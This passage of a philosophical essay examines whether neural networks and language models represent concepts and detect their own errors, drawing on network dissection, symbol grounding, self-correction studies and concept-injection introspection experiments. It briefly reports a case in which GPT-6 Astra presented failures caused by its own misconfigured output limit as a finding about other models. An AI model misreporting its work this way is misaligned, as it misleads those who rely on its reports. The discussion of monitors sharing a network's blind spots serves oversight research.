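The evidence that single units hold these concepts is much weaker. The usual method, network dissection, compares the part of an image where a unit is most active with the part that a person has marked as, say, an aeroplane:

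overlap score = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 4 per cent, and even the best units they presented scored no more than 30 per cent. A score of 30 per cent reflects more overlap than the number suggests, since two regions of 100 pixels each get that score when they share 46 pixels. But they need to share only 8 pixels to score 4 per cent. In one network, as many as 37 units counted as aeroplane detectors. Later work found that removing units reduced performance on the related class by about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case.

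Freiesleben lists Räz among those who think individual units represent concepts, but Räz says that representations are distributed and may extend over several layers.

### Concepts from text alone

Language models are a harder case, because many have learned only from text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* reports a test in which the model LLaMA3-70B was given descriptions of objects and asked for the matching words, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Before each question, the model saw examples that paired descriptions of other things with the right words. It gave the exact word about 80 per cent of the time with one example, and about 89 per cent with 24.

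In one variation, the researchers included a misleading example that paired the description they were about to test with a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the string. As they added correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word instead, which suggests that it was not simply looking up descriptions in a list.

The researchers also recorded the model's internal activity for each description and measured how similar every object's pattern was to every other's. These similarities hardly depended on which examples the model was given, and those formed after 24 examples correlated at 0.97 with those formed after 120. They also matched human judgements fairly well. Using them to sort objects into categories that people had chosen gave the right category 91 per cent of the time. When people had to pick the odd one out of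 three objects, the patterns predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and a ceiling of about 68 per cent set by people's disagreements with one another. The patterns matched people's judgements least well where people had relied on colour or texture.

This is good evidence that a model can learn from text alone how people relate thousands of things to one another, but weaker evidence that the model uses what it has learned. Models whose similarities resembled those of LLaMA3-70B did better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, but the researchers did not alter the patterns to test the effect. They acknowledge that models do not necessarily draw on these representations during ordinary text generation.

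### When a pattern can be wrong

Even a pattern that a network uses may not be about trees. A lamp post with a hanging basket might produce the same hidden activity as a tree. If the activity stands for whatever produces it, then it stands for both trees and such lamp posts, and the network has made no mistake. The philosopher Fred Dretske's definition of information raises a similar problem, because a state carries the information that a tree is present only if one is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* points out that misrepresentation would be impossible if representing something always meant carrying this kind of information.

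Yetman does not think that a representation has to be capable of being wrong. Harding requires this because accurate representations should explain success and inaccurate ones failure. Yetman replies that a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right will serve a driver who stays on them, while someone who systematically misreads a perfect map will get lost. These examples break the link between accuracy and success, but both assume that a map can be accurate or inaccurate regardless of how the driver uses it. The tree network's activity must also be capable of being accurate or inaccurate regardless of how it is used if calling a lamp post a tree is to count as an error.

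Ruth Millikan's account of biological functions explains where a standard of correctness could come from. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. One theory applies the same idea to representation, holding that a frog's internal state represents flies because of what such states did for the frog's ancestors. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) give the example of brain cells that respond to edges in what we see in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, it misrepresents. They argue that a representation needs both a causal connection with the thing it represents and a history of selection or learning that turns the connection into a function.

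De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, uses history to distinguish representing something from merely conforming to a law. The visual system finds edges by calculating how quickly brightness changes, which mathematicians would do with calculus. A falling stone's motion also follows equations from calculus, but nobody thinks the stone represents them. According to de Sousa, the difference is that the cells in the visual system are there because of what their calculations do for the animal.

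De Sousa's account also distinguishes intrinsic from derived aboutness. A green dot on a map stands for a tree because people have agreed that it does, so its aboutness is derived from theirs. A person's thought about a tree is intrinsically about the tree because it does not depend on an interpreter. De Sousa holds that a thermostat has only its designers' purposes, and that making it more complicated would not give it any of its own.

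Is the tree network more like the thermostat or the eye? De Sousa requires an evolutionary history, which the network lacks. But he also says that if a machine learned its own categories, guided only by some very general values, those categories really would be its own. The tree network did not learn this way, because a person had already sorted its photographs. Someone who accepts learned functions can reply that children also get many of their categories from other people. On this view, the network's activity would keep the function that training gave it even if everyone who could interpret the output died.

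I find this reply convincing but incomplete, because it does not tell us exactly which function training produced. Suppose training strengthened the network's response to bright sky because every tree in the training set stood under a bright sky. We could say the resulting pattern has the function of marking sky, since that is what it detects, or of marking trees, since that is why detecting sky was useful. If its function is to mark trees, it misrepresents the fig in the lobby, but if its function is to mark sky, it is correct that the lobby has none, and the mistake comes from treating the absence of sky as evidence that there is no tree. Adding photographs of indoor trees and treeless skies would make the response to sky much less useful, so we would have more reason to say that whatever pattern survived that training was about trees.

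### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He called this the symbol grounding problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain it with his example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each unfamiliar word leads only to more unfamiliar words. Harnad suggested connecting symbols to sensory representations, and hoped connectionist networks could provide them.

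Language models that learn only from text seem to have the dictionary problem even though they are connectionist networks. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable carrying messages between two castaways on separate islands. It learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers them itself. It might write sensibly about coconuts without knowing what a coconut is.

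Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people who discuss this problem often confuse different kinds of grounding. It can be useful to link a word to sensory states, other words, stored facts or what another speaker understands, but how each of these connects to the world also needs explaining. Solving the problem requires what they call referential grounding, a connection between a representation and the thing it is about.

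An experiment with colours shows why relations between words are not enough to determine what the words refer to. As Yetman reports, Patel and Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and tested it on codes from another part. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they shuffled the pairs at random. They then changed which names went with which codes but kept the relations between colours the same, and the model did about as well, at 36 per cent. It had evidently learned something about how colours are related, but the same relations fit more than one assignment of names, so they cannot by themselves determine which colour "red" refers to.

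Something has to connect the whole structure to the world, and Coelho Mollo and Millière think that people's writing can help. To challenge the intuition behind the octopus thought experiment, they imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict these recordings would have rich sensory information, but like a language model, it would have no direct contact with the world and would learn only from traces of other people's interactions with it. If indirect contact rules out grounding for language models, it also rules it out for this network.

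### What is the system for?

On one philosophical view, a system's function decides whether it can share our concepts. A model whose only function is to continue text needs to represent words and how they follow one another. It may correctly say that oaks grow from acorns, but it can do this by registering that such sentences are common, and for the same reason it may repeat common mistakes about oaks. Using the model to identify a tree does not change what its states are about, because that use played no part in shaping them.

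A chatbot that engineers build to diagnose diseased trees has a different function. It succeeds only if it is right about the trees, so it needs states that track bark, leaves and fungi. The argument then draws on social externalism, the view that a word's meaning in a community helps determine what each user's concept refers to. This would explain why someone who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles still has a belief about arthritis. In the same way, a chatbot could acquire the concept of an elm without seeing one, by using the word as others do and accepting correction from botanists.

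The two systems differ less sharply than this suggests, because a part of a system can have a different job from the whole. Othello-GPT only had to continue lists of moves, but it developed patterns that correspond to the squares of a board. Similarly, keeping track of which trees a forester has felled may make it easier for a model to continue the forester's diary. Although a purely linguistic task does not guarantee representations of trees, as the argument claims, it may still produce representations of things other than words.

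Training with human feedback may be what makes the internal states of many current models stand for things in the world. Engineers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on people's judgements of its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models trained this way are particularly good candidates for grounding. If people prefer true answers about elms, training favours states that help the model describe elms correctly. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that such training mainly adjusts a model's output without altering its internal representations much. Earlier models had similar abilities without this training.

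If functions depend on history, though, a state can gain a new function without changing much. Feathers may first have kept animals warm and later survived because they also helped with flight. Similarly, training on human feedback could preserve a pattern that training on prediction had already produced, but for a new reason. A more serious worry is that raters reward answers that seem true to them. If a false claim about elms sounds convincing, training will favour whatever produces it, so a state that helps to please the raters might not have the function of tracking elms.

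### Pictures and tools

Many models now take images as well as text. One way to train them is to have the model judge whether a picture and a caption belong together, which aligns its representations of the two. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. If a model connects the word "elm" to a representation of a picture, we still have to explain what makes that representation about elms. The tree network shows this, since it may have learned only about the sky even though it has received only pictures.

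Pictures provide information that text lacks, and might well fill the gaps in colour and texture that researchers found in LLaMA3-70B. They also connect a model to things that nobody has described. A model that can see a photograph of a particular elm does not have to rely on what the tree's owner noticed about it.

Tools can make a bigger difference, depending on the tool. A tool that retrieves articles from a database only gives the model more text to interpret, while one that runs a program returns a result that depends on the program, whatever the model predicted. When someone is using the model, it may detect a mistake from that result, but the history of its states stays the same. If the model runs programs during training, and the training rewards programs that work, states that track how programs behave will survive because they track it. On a functional account, that kind of history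 can give a state its content.

### Two parts that both rely on the sky

Freiesleben mentions a classifier that may learn to distinguish huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. Suppose the tree network relies on the sky in the same way, and engineers add a monitor that does too. When they show the system the fig in the lobby, the network detects no sky and outputs "not a tree". The monitor also detects no sky and gives the same wrong output, so nothing in the system detects the error.

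The network and the monitor will sometimes disagree, but their disagreements will be about sky, not trees. Suppose there are 2,000 photographs, half of them of trees. Sky appears in 900 of the tree photographs and 200 of the others. The network answers "tree" whenever it detects sky, and it is wrong about whether sky is present in 5 per cent of photographs. The monitor also looks for sky but is wrong in only 1 per cent, and its errors are independent of the network's.

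The network gets 370 photographs wrong. In 85 of these it misreads the sky, and the monitor flags about 84 of them. In the other 285 it reads the sky correctly, but the sky is a misleading cue to the tree. The monitor flags only about 3 of these, because it misreads the sky in them itself. The monitor also flags about 31 photographs that the network gets right. In 15 of those, the network misread a misleading sky and so got the tree right by luck.

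If the monitor's output always takes precedence, the system detects sky correctly 99 per cent of the time instead of 95. Its accuracy about trees rises only from 81.5 to 84.3 per cent, and even a monitor that detected sky perfectly could not raise it above 85. The system judges and corrects itself through parts that affect each other, but what it is getting better at is detecting sky. If we ignored grounding, we would credit it with the concept of a tree just because its designers call the output "tree".

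An ungrounded monitor can therefore detect disagreement between the two parts, but not error. Its objection can concern a mistake about trees only if something, perhaps a history of training, makes the states of both parts correct or incorrect depending on facts about trees. Even a grounded monitor would need evidence other than the sky, such as the fig's leaves and bark, to notice the fig.

If a language model's training text repeats a false belief about elms, the model's answer and its check of that answer may both reflect the belief. Their agreement is then no evidence that the answer is true. A photograph of an elm, or a gardener's report that the recommended treatment killed the tree, could provide independent evidence for the check.

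## Do today's language models notice and correct their own mistakes?

Noticing an error while answering, judging a finished answer and correcting an error are separate abilities, and the same language model can be much better at one than at another. Suppose someone asks a model which tree conkers grow on, and it begins to explain that they grow on the sweet chestnut. It might break off partway through and point out that sweet chestnuts are the ones people eat. It might finish the explanation but answer no when asked whether it was right. It might also catch the mistake and still be unable to name the horse chestnut.

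### Help from outside

Many corrections rely on external checks rather than the model's own judgement. A model that writes a program can run it against a set of tests, and one that writes a proof can submit it to a proof checker, which accepts it only if every step follows. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, among language models' recent successes. When a proof checker rejects a step, the model only has to repair a mistake that the checker has already found.

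When a program fails a test, either the program or the test may be wrong, and the model still has to work out which. People rely on outside evidence too, but someone who feels that a stick is straight when it looks bent in water still has to take what they feel as evidence against what they saw. A model that uses tools can therefore still be correcting itself, as long as the model itself works out that the result counts against its answer.

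Strong models sometimes fail to notice and correct their own mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave several models tasks from its own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. Although its own results contained evidence of the mistake, it reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

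Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, summarises the discouraging results of earlier research on correction without outside help. In 2024 Huang and colleagues found that language models struggle to correct their reasoning without external feedback, and Kamoi and colleagues concluded from a survey that the main obstacle is detecting the error. Tyen and colleagues found that models could not locate mistakes in reasoning but could often fix them once told where they were. Two studies from 2026 examine error detection more closely, and they seem at first to disagree.

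### Judging a finished answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have second-order confidence, which draws on more than the evidence behind the answer. They mainly tested Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on 7,227 trivia questions. Gemma answered each question and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it the question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no, and finally asked for a second answer. Gemma always produced the most probable next word, so a better second answer could not be due to luck in random sampling.

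Gemma missed most of its mistakes, though the answers it rejected were usually wrong. It got 75.5 per cent of the questions right at the first attempt. It accepted 98 per cent of its right answers, but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones. Out of every 1,000 answers, it therefore rejected about 78 of the 245 wrong ones and 15 of the 755 right ones.

Gemma was much better at selecting which wrong answers to retry than at correcting them. It changed 97 per cent of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27 per cent of those it had accepted. In both groups, about a third of the changed answers were right. Per 1,000 questions, Gemma changed roughly 120 wrong answers and corrected about 40 of them, and its overall accuracy rose to 79.2 per cent.

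The researchers tested whether three sources of information could predict these outcomes: the probability Gemma had given to the words of its answer, its stated confidence, and a probe on its internal activity. Each source's score is the chance that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen answer that Gemma accepted against a randomly chosen one that it rejected. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1.

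Among wrong answers, word probabilities were no better than guessing at predicting whether Gemma would accept or reject its answer (a score of 0.48), which counts against the idea that Gemma's verdicts only reflect how readily it produced the answer. Stated confidence scored 0.74, and the probe did better still, as the table shows. "Outward signals" are the best combination of stated confidence, word probabilities and similar measures that the researchers could take without looking inside the model.

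| Prediction for Gemma | Outward signals | Probe on internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on all answers | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Verdict on wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Whether a wrong answer changes | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Whether the change gives the right answer | 0.48 | 0.61 |

The probe used Gemma's activity at the line break immediately after the answer. Gemma processes text in order, so its activity there can reflect the question and the answer but not the later instruction to check. Gemma had evidently begun to assess the answer before it reached that instruction.

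The last row of the table is the most interesting for repair but also the weakest. Its score of 0.61 means the probe would put 39 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order, and the score is based on only 856 changed answers. The score was higher for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B (0.77), and when Gemma judged whether one sentence follows from another (0.86). Kumaran and colleagues also checked whether the line-break activity merely marks easy questions. They added an estimate of how likely Gemma was to know each answer, and the activity still improved the predictions.

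To find out whether Gemma uses this signal, the researchers scrambled the answer in the prompt, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone, in one layer, brought back about 74 per cent of that ability. Restoring the activity at the next position, where a probe could read much the same information, brought back none of it. Deleting the activity at the line break from an otherwise intact run did not make Gemma's verdicts worse, apparently because the last word of the answer carries the same signal. In certain middle layers, disrupting both places made the verdicts worse than disrupting the last word alone.

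This is good evidence for a monitor whose signal influences the model's verdict, which is part of what integration requires. The interventions tested only the verdict, so the idea that the same signal also guides the second answer is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

Allen's criteria apply to one concept at a time, so an average over thousands of trivia questions doesn't show how well Gemma notices its mistakes about trees. An error monitor may also use a shortcut. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that small models check arithmetic with components that match digits on the surface, which can reject a wrong sum without doing the addition.

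### Noticing a mistake halfway through

Theron asked whether models notice an error while they are still working. Four open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 (14.7 billion weights), made 15,200 attempts at mathematics problems. After each step, the models had to state as percentages their confidence in that step and their confidence that everything so far was right.

Theron kept the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes got wrong, so that failures would not simply come from problems it couldn't solve. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then looked for the first mistake in each attempt, without seeing the percentages. It found errors in 2,017 attempts. Theron checked 30 of its judgements by hand and agreed on the exact step in 28, so the locations are fairly reliable.

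The models' stated confidence rarely fell much when they made a mistake. At the first wrong step, average confidence that everything so far was right ranged from 95.1 per cent in Qwen to 99.9 per cent in Phi-4. Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7 per cent of first errors, but also at 4.1 per cent of matching correct steps. Drops that large occurred at fewer than 2 per cent of errors in Qwen and Mistral, and at none in Phi-4.

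When Theron compared only steps at the same point in a solution, the models' overall confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.56 at separating sound steps from unsound ones, using the same pair-ranking score as before. Without that restriction, simply ranking earlier steps as more likely to be sound, regardless of the mathematics, would have scored about 0.7, because later steps are more likely to follow a mistake.

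The models also failed to let small doubts add up. If each of five steps has a 95 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

A model that reports 95 per cent for every step should therefore report about 77 per cent for the whole. Instead, the overall percentages stayed close to the one for the latest step.

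In the second half of the study, Theron cut solutions off just after the first mistake, replaced both percentages with either 95 or 10, and let the model continue. The 10 contained no information about what was wrong. Theron did the same after correct steps in error-free solutions. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | After an error: 95 inserted | After an error: 10 inserted | After a correct step: 95 inserted | After a correct step: 10 inserted |
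|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

Doubt in the right place helped every model, Phi-4 most. It helped more when the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine the work whenever the model's overall confidence was below 50 per cent. With that instruction, Phi-4 recovered from 38.5 per cent of errors and Llama from 32.5 per cent. So these models could repair some mistakes that they had shown no sign of noticing.

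With the instruction to re-examine, inserting a 10 to signal doubt after a correct step cut Llama's success from 76.2 to 53.4 per cent. The number made Llama reconsider whether or not there was an error to find. In both cases, it used words such as "wait" or "recalculate" in 92 per cent of its continuations.

A warning is therefore worth giving only if enough warnings are justified. Theron calculates the threshold as follows:

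share of warnings that must be justified = loss after correct steps / (gain after errors + loss after correct steps)

Without the instruction, Llama gained 10.2 points after errors and lost 13.0 after correct steps, which gives a threshold of 13.0 / 23.2, or 56 per cent. Across the models and prompts, the threshold ranged from about 20 per cent for Phi-4 to 81 per cent for Mistral. A monitor that checks every step needs to be better than these thresholds suggest, because it has many chances to interrupt correct work. If it wrongly objects to 5 per cent of correct steps, it will interrupt about 23 per cent of solutions before they reach a mistake at step six.

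The models also recovered from some errors on their own. When Theron left Qwen's original high percentages in place, 21.4 per cent of its continuations still ended with the right answer, though only 1.4 per cent contained words that signal reconsideration. Theron attributes this to chance differences between continuations. A solution can return to the right answer without the model noticing an error.

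### One model, two results

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. It distinguished its right trivia answers from its wrong ones about as well as Gemma did, but its percentages were almost useless for finding errors in mathematics. The difference between the studies' results therefore can't be due to one of them using a better model.

The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the trivia study, Qwen judged a short, finished answer with a yes or no. In the mathematics study, it rated a step in the middle of a solution that it was about to continue. Similarly, a person who is sure of a proof while writing it may notice a gap when rereading it the next morning. Checking a line of algebra may also require redoing it, whereas recognising that a name doesn't fit a trivia question may only require knowing which names and topics go together.

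Theron offers three explanations for the failure and does not choose between them. A model may tend to continue as though a step it has written were sound. It may be unable to check the mathematics at all. Or its internal activity may register the problem without affecting the percentages it writes. The trivia study makes the third explanation plausible, since Gemma's stated confidence left out much of what the probe found. But Gemma's stated confidence was still a fair guide to its accuracy, unlike the percentages in the mathematics study.

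Researchers could separate these explanations by showing a model its own unfinished solution in a fresh prompt, without the percentages, and asking whether the last step is right. If the model found the errors, the trouble would be in judging steps while working. If it didn't, a probe at the end of each step could show whether the information was there at all. Theron suggests running the fresh-prompt control next.

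The self-correction condition does not specify when a network must notice its mistakes, so a model could satisfy it even if, like many people, it often catches them only on rereading. But users don't benefit from that ability unless they ask the model to check its answer, and in ordinary use they don't do this for most answers.

### Explaining a rhyme and writing one

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme. Asked about the result, it correctly answered that the words did not rhyme. The paper calls a model's grasp of a concept "potemkin" when the model passes the tests that would establish understanding in a person but gets other uses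 of the concept wrong.

Their definition is formal. Take every string of text that bears on a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haikus. An interpretation is a function f that assigns 1 to each string that it counts as valid and 0 to each that it does not. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and to understand the concept is to have that one:

f(x) = f*(x) for every relevant string x

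Nobody can check every string, but people's mistakes follow patterns. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write poems with the same error. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person would answer entirely correctly only if they had the correct interpretation. If a model can answer a keystone correctly while f differs from f* on other strings, then passing the keystone doesn't show that a model has the correct interpretation, though it does for a person.

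The researchers tested seven models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama-3.3 70B, Qwen2-VL 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly. When sorting examples from non-examples, they were wrong about 27.5 per cent of the time. The paper reports this as 0.55 because, for this task only, it doubles the error rate so that guessing scores 1. The models failed 40 per cent of the time on each of the other two tasks, which were producing an example that met certain constraints and editing something so that it became an example or stopped being one.

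These gaps are large, but the comparison with people is less secure than the measurements. The researchers assume that a person who can define a concept can use it. They support this with examples of errors that no such person would make, but they don't report people's scores on the same tasks. Many students can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one in iambic pentameter. The researchers partly address this by crediting a model with a concept only if it classifies some examples correctly as well as defining the concept. Under this stricter requirement, performance on further examples was only modestly better.

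The definition is also stricter than our ordinary standard. It requires agreement with f* on every string, so under it a botanist who misclassifies one odd shrub does not understand "tree". Allen asks only that an animal tell some Xs from some non-Xs and catch some of its errors. A model that gets a quarter of the examples wrong could meet the first of these criteria if it does better than chance, but it would still have to detect some of its errors.

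Another of the paper's tests addresses that question more directly. The researchers asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to produce an example or a non-example of a concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own output and asked whether it was an example. On average, the models' answers contradicted what they had been asked to produce in about 11 per cent of cases (the paper reports double this rate, 0.22). The rate was about 32 per cent for GPT-4o and under 2 per cent for o3-mini.

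The researchers treat a model's disagreement with its own output as a sign of incoherence, but for the self-correction condition it can be a good sign. When GPT-4o wrote a line that did not rhyme and then judged that it did not rhyme, it detected an error, yet this counted as incoherence. A model that wrote the same line and approved it would have counted as coherent. Gemini 2.0 failed 41 per cent of the tasks that required it to produce examples, yet it disagreed with its own productions less than 5 per cent of the time. Although the two sets of tasks were different, Gemini seems more likely to be overlooking its mistakes than making few.

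We can't tell the good disagreements from the bad without knowing which of the two answers was right. In a third test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers, including some that were deliberately faulty. Their grades differed from the expected ones in about 31 per cent of cases, which shows that something is wrong in either the answering or the grading. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose fathers' and mothers' grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they would be third cousins. When the researchers had Claude grade that answer, it rejected it. A model that acted on every such objection would spoil some right answers, as Llama did when Theron made it doubt correct steps.

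### The strongest models

All of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Theron warns against extending the results to models with 70 billion weights or more, or to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length and to go back when an approach fails. Kumaran and colleagues did not test a reasoning model, but they suggest that reasoning models may have learned to act on the kind of signal they found in Gemma.

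Kelly and colleagues tested 18 current models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When models got credit for a family only if they were consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8 per cent, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4 per cent.

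These figures show that most of the failures were lapses, because the top five models could solve every family when given several tries. A model that counts the mugs correctly in one version and miscounts them in the next has what it needs to recognise the second answer as a mistake, if something leads it to check. The figures are not an estimate of how often the models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong.

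The models did not always catch their mistakes when given more time to think. Visual questions accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with them than with text and symbols. This may be because a model that has misread a picture checks its answer against the same misreading. The exam didn't measure how well the models could judge their answers afterwards, because it only required them to give answers.

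*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round of Epoch AI's tests, in which none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The tests measured the quality of the work, but not whether the models could have found its faults themselves.

A model may also be worse at recognising errors in its own work than in someone else's. Gemma was better at rejecting plausible wrong answers planted by researchers than wrong answers it had produced itself. This could happen without favouritism, because Gemma's stored information supported its own wrong answers more strongly than the planted ones. When Gemma uses that information again to check its answers, the errors still look plausible. The same reasoning applies to people, who are often bad at proofreading what they have just written.

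There is clear evidence that the strongest models miss some errors and make lapses that they could in principle catch. This does not show that they monitor themselves as poorly as Theron's four models did. To find out, researchers would have to repeat both 2026 studies on the strongest models, including the part that requires access to internal activity. For most of these models, only the developers have that access.

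### Does a correction last?

Allen's third criterion requires the organism to become better at telling Xs from other things because it detected its errors, so correcting an answer is not enough. When Gemma rejected an answer and gave a better one, its weights did not change. Because it always chose the most probable word, it would have given the same wrong answer if the researchers had asked the original question again in a fresh prompt, however many times it had already corrected that answer.

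A correction can affect what a model does later in the same conversation. The model's withdrawal of "sweet chestnut" stays in the text that it processes before each new word, and models use earlier examples in a text to handle later ones. LLaMA3-70B matched descriptions to words more accurately after 24 examples than after one. A model that has noticed that it confused two kinds of chestnut may well be more careful with the next pair of similar trees.

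To test this, researchers could have a model judge some tree descriptions, ask it to review its answers, and then give it new descriptions. In one comparison conversation, the model would see the same first descriptions and answers but have no chance to review them. In another, the researchers would give it the right answers. If the model did better on the new descriptions after its own review than after no review, and the gain came from cases where it had found real errors, it would meet Allen's criterion for as long as the conversation lasted.

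Engineers can make corrections last longer by having a model save notes and adding them to later conversations. A note that conkers grow on the horse chestnut would fix one answer, but a note to check the leaves before naming a chestnut might also improve the model's judgements about new trees, which is closer to what Allen requires. The notes would not change the model's weights, but a forester who relies on a field notebook also keeps part of what they have learned outside their head.

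Training could build corrections into the weights. Kumaran and colleagues propose that the signal at the line break might serve as a reward when developers train models to reason. If the reward came from the model's own assessment, with no one supplying the right answer, any later improvement would come from errors the model itself had detected. But such training could also entrench errors. Out of every 1,000 answers, Gemma rejected 78 wrong ones and 15 right ones, and accepted 167 wrong ones. Training that discouraged the answers it rejected and reinforced those it accepted would reinforce about twice as many errors as it discouraged.

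A correction may not have to last. Some people with severe amnesia can follow a conversation, notice a slip and correct it, then forget the exchange within minutes, yet we do not conclude that they lack the concepts they used. Allen's criteria set no minimum period for the improvement, and he offers them as evidence for a concept, so failing the third criterion would leave open whether a system has the concept. However, most people with amnesia acquired their concepts earlier, over years in which their corrections did last, whereas a language model acquired whatever concepts it has in training, where the error signal came from outside the model.

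The answer also depends on whether we are asking about the character in a single conversation or the underlying model. If we credit beliefs to the character, as one defence of belief talk suggested, it can notice its mistake about conkers and do better for the rest of the conversation. The underlying model learns nothing from this, so it may answer "sweet chestnut" again when the next person asks.

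## Do language models judge themselves by their inner states or by their own text?

Suppose a model writes that conkers grow on the sweet chestnut, and the user asks whether that is right. The model could reread the sentence and compare it with what it knows about trees. If that is all it does, another model with the same knowledge could check the sentence just as well. The check would then resemble a second opinion more than the work of an integrated monitor, which acts on the states behind an answer.

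The signal that researchers found in Gemma at the line break after an answer doesn't show whether Gemma judges itself by its inner states or by its own text. They showed Gemma its answer as text, so the signal formed while Gemma was reading, and it might have formed the same way if someone else had written the answer.

In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether a model judges itself by its inner states or by its own text. A model stores some of its internal activity from each word it processes and uses that activity later. But its weights and the text so far determine the activity, so the model could in principle recover anything the activity contains by processing the text again. To find out which one a model relies on, researchers have to change the activity without changing the text.

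### Does rereading count?

People check their work on paper too. A forester who rereads last year's survey might find a hornbeam listed as a beech and correct it, with no memory of having written the entry. We would say the forester had caught their own mistake, even though a colleague could have caught it just as easily.

Some philosophers think that much of our self-knowledge is indirect. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, contrast such views with those on which we know our own states through an inner sense or by having thoughts about them. Among the indirect views, Peter Carruthers holds that we interpret ourselves with the same abilities we use on other people. Alex Byrne holds that we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true, so someone who wonders whether they believe it will rain looks at the sky.

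The self-correction condition requires a network to judge and correct its answers, not to describe how it reached them, and it can meet this condition by rereading its own text. But rereading is weaker evidence of integration. The forester can usually also remember hesitating over the bark, which a colleague with only the survey cannot know. A thinker that could learn about its own judgements only by reading them would be like the two foresters who check each other's work by exchanging remarks. Experiments are needed to find out whether models have anything closer to the forester's memory.

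### Putting a concept into a model's activity

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, altered the internal activity of several of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed. To obtain a pattern for "bread", he gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activity in one layer just before it began to reply. He then subtracted its average activity for the same request about other words:

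bread pattern = activity for "bread" − average activity for other words

Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity at various strengths, a method called concept injection. It works the same way as adding the sky direction to the tree network's hidden units.

Researchers told the model that they could inject "thoughts" into its activity and would do so on some trials. They asked it whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before the words "Trial 1" and continued through the model's reply. The prompt was the same with or without an injection.

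Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words. He counted a trial as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before writing the concept's name, and then named the right concept. The order matters because a model that has already started writing about the concept could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models gave a false alarm.

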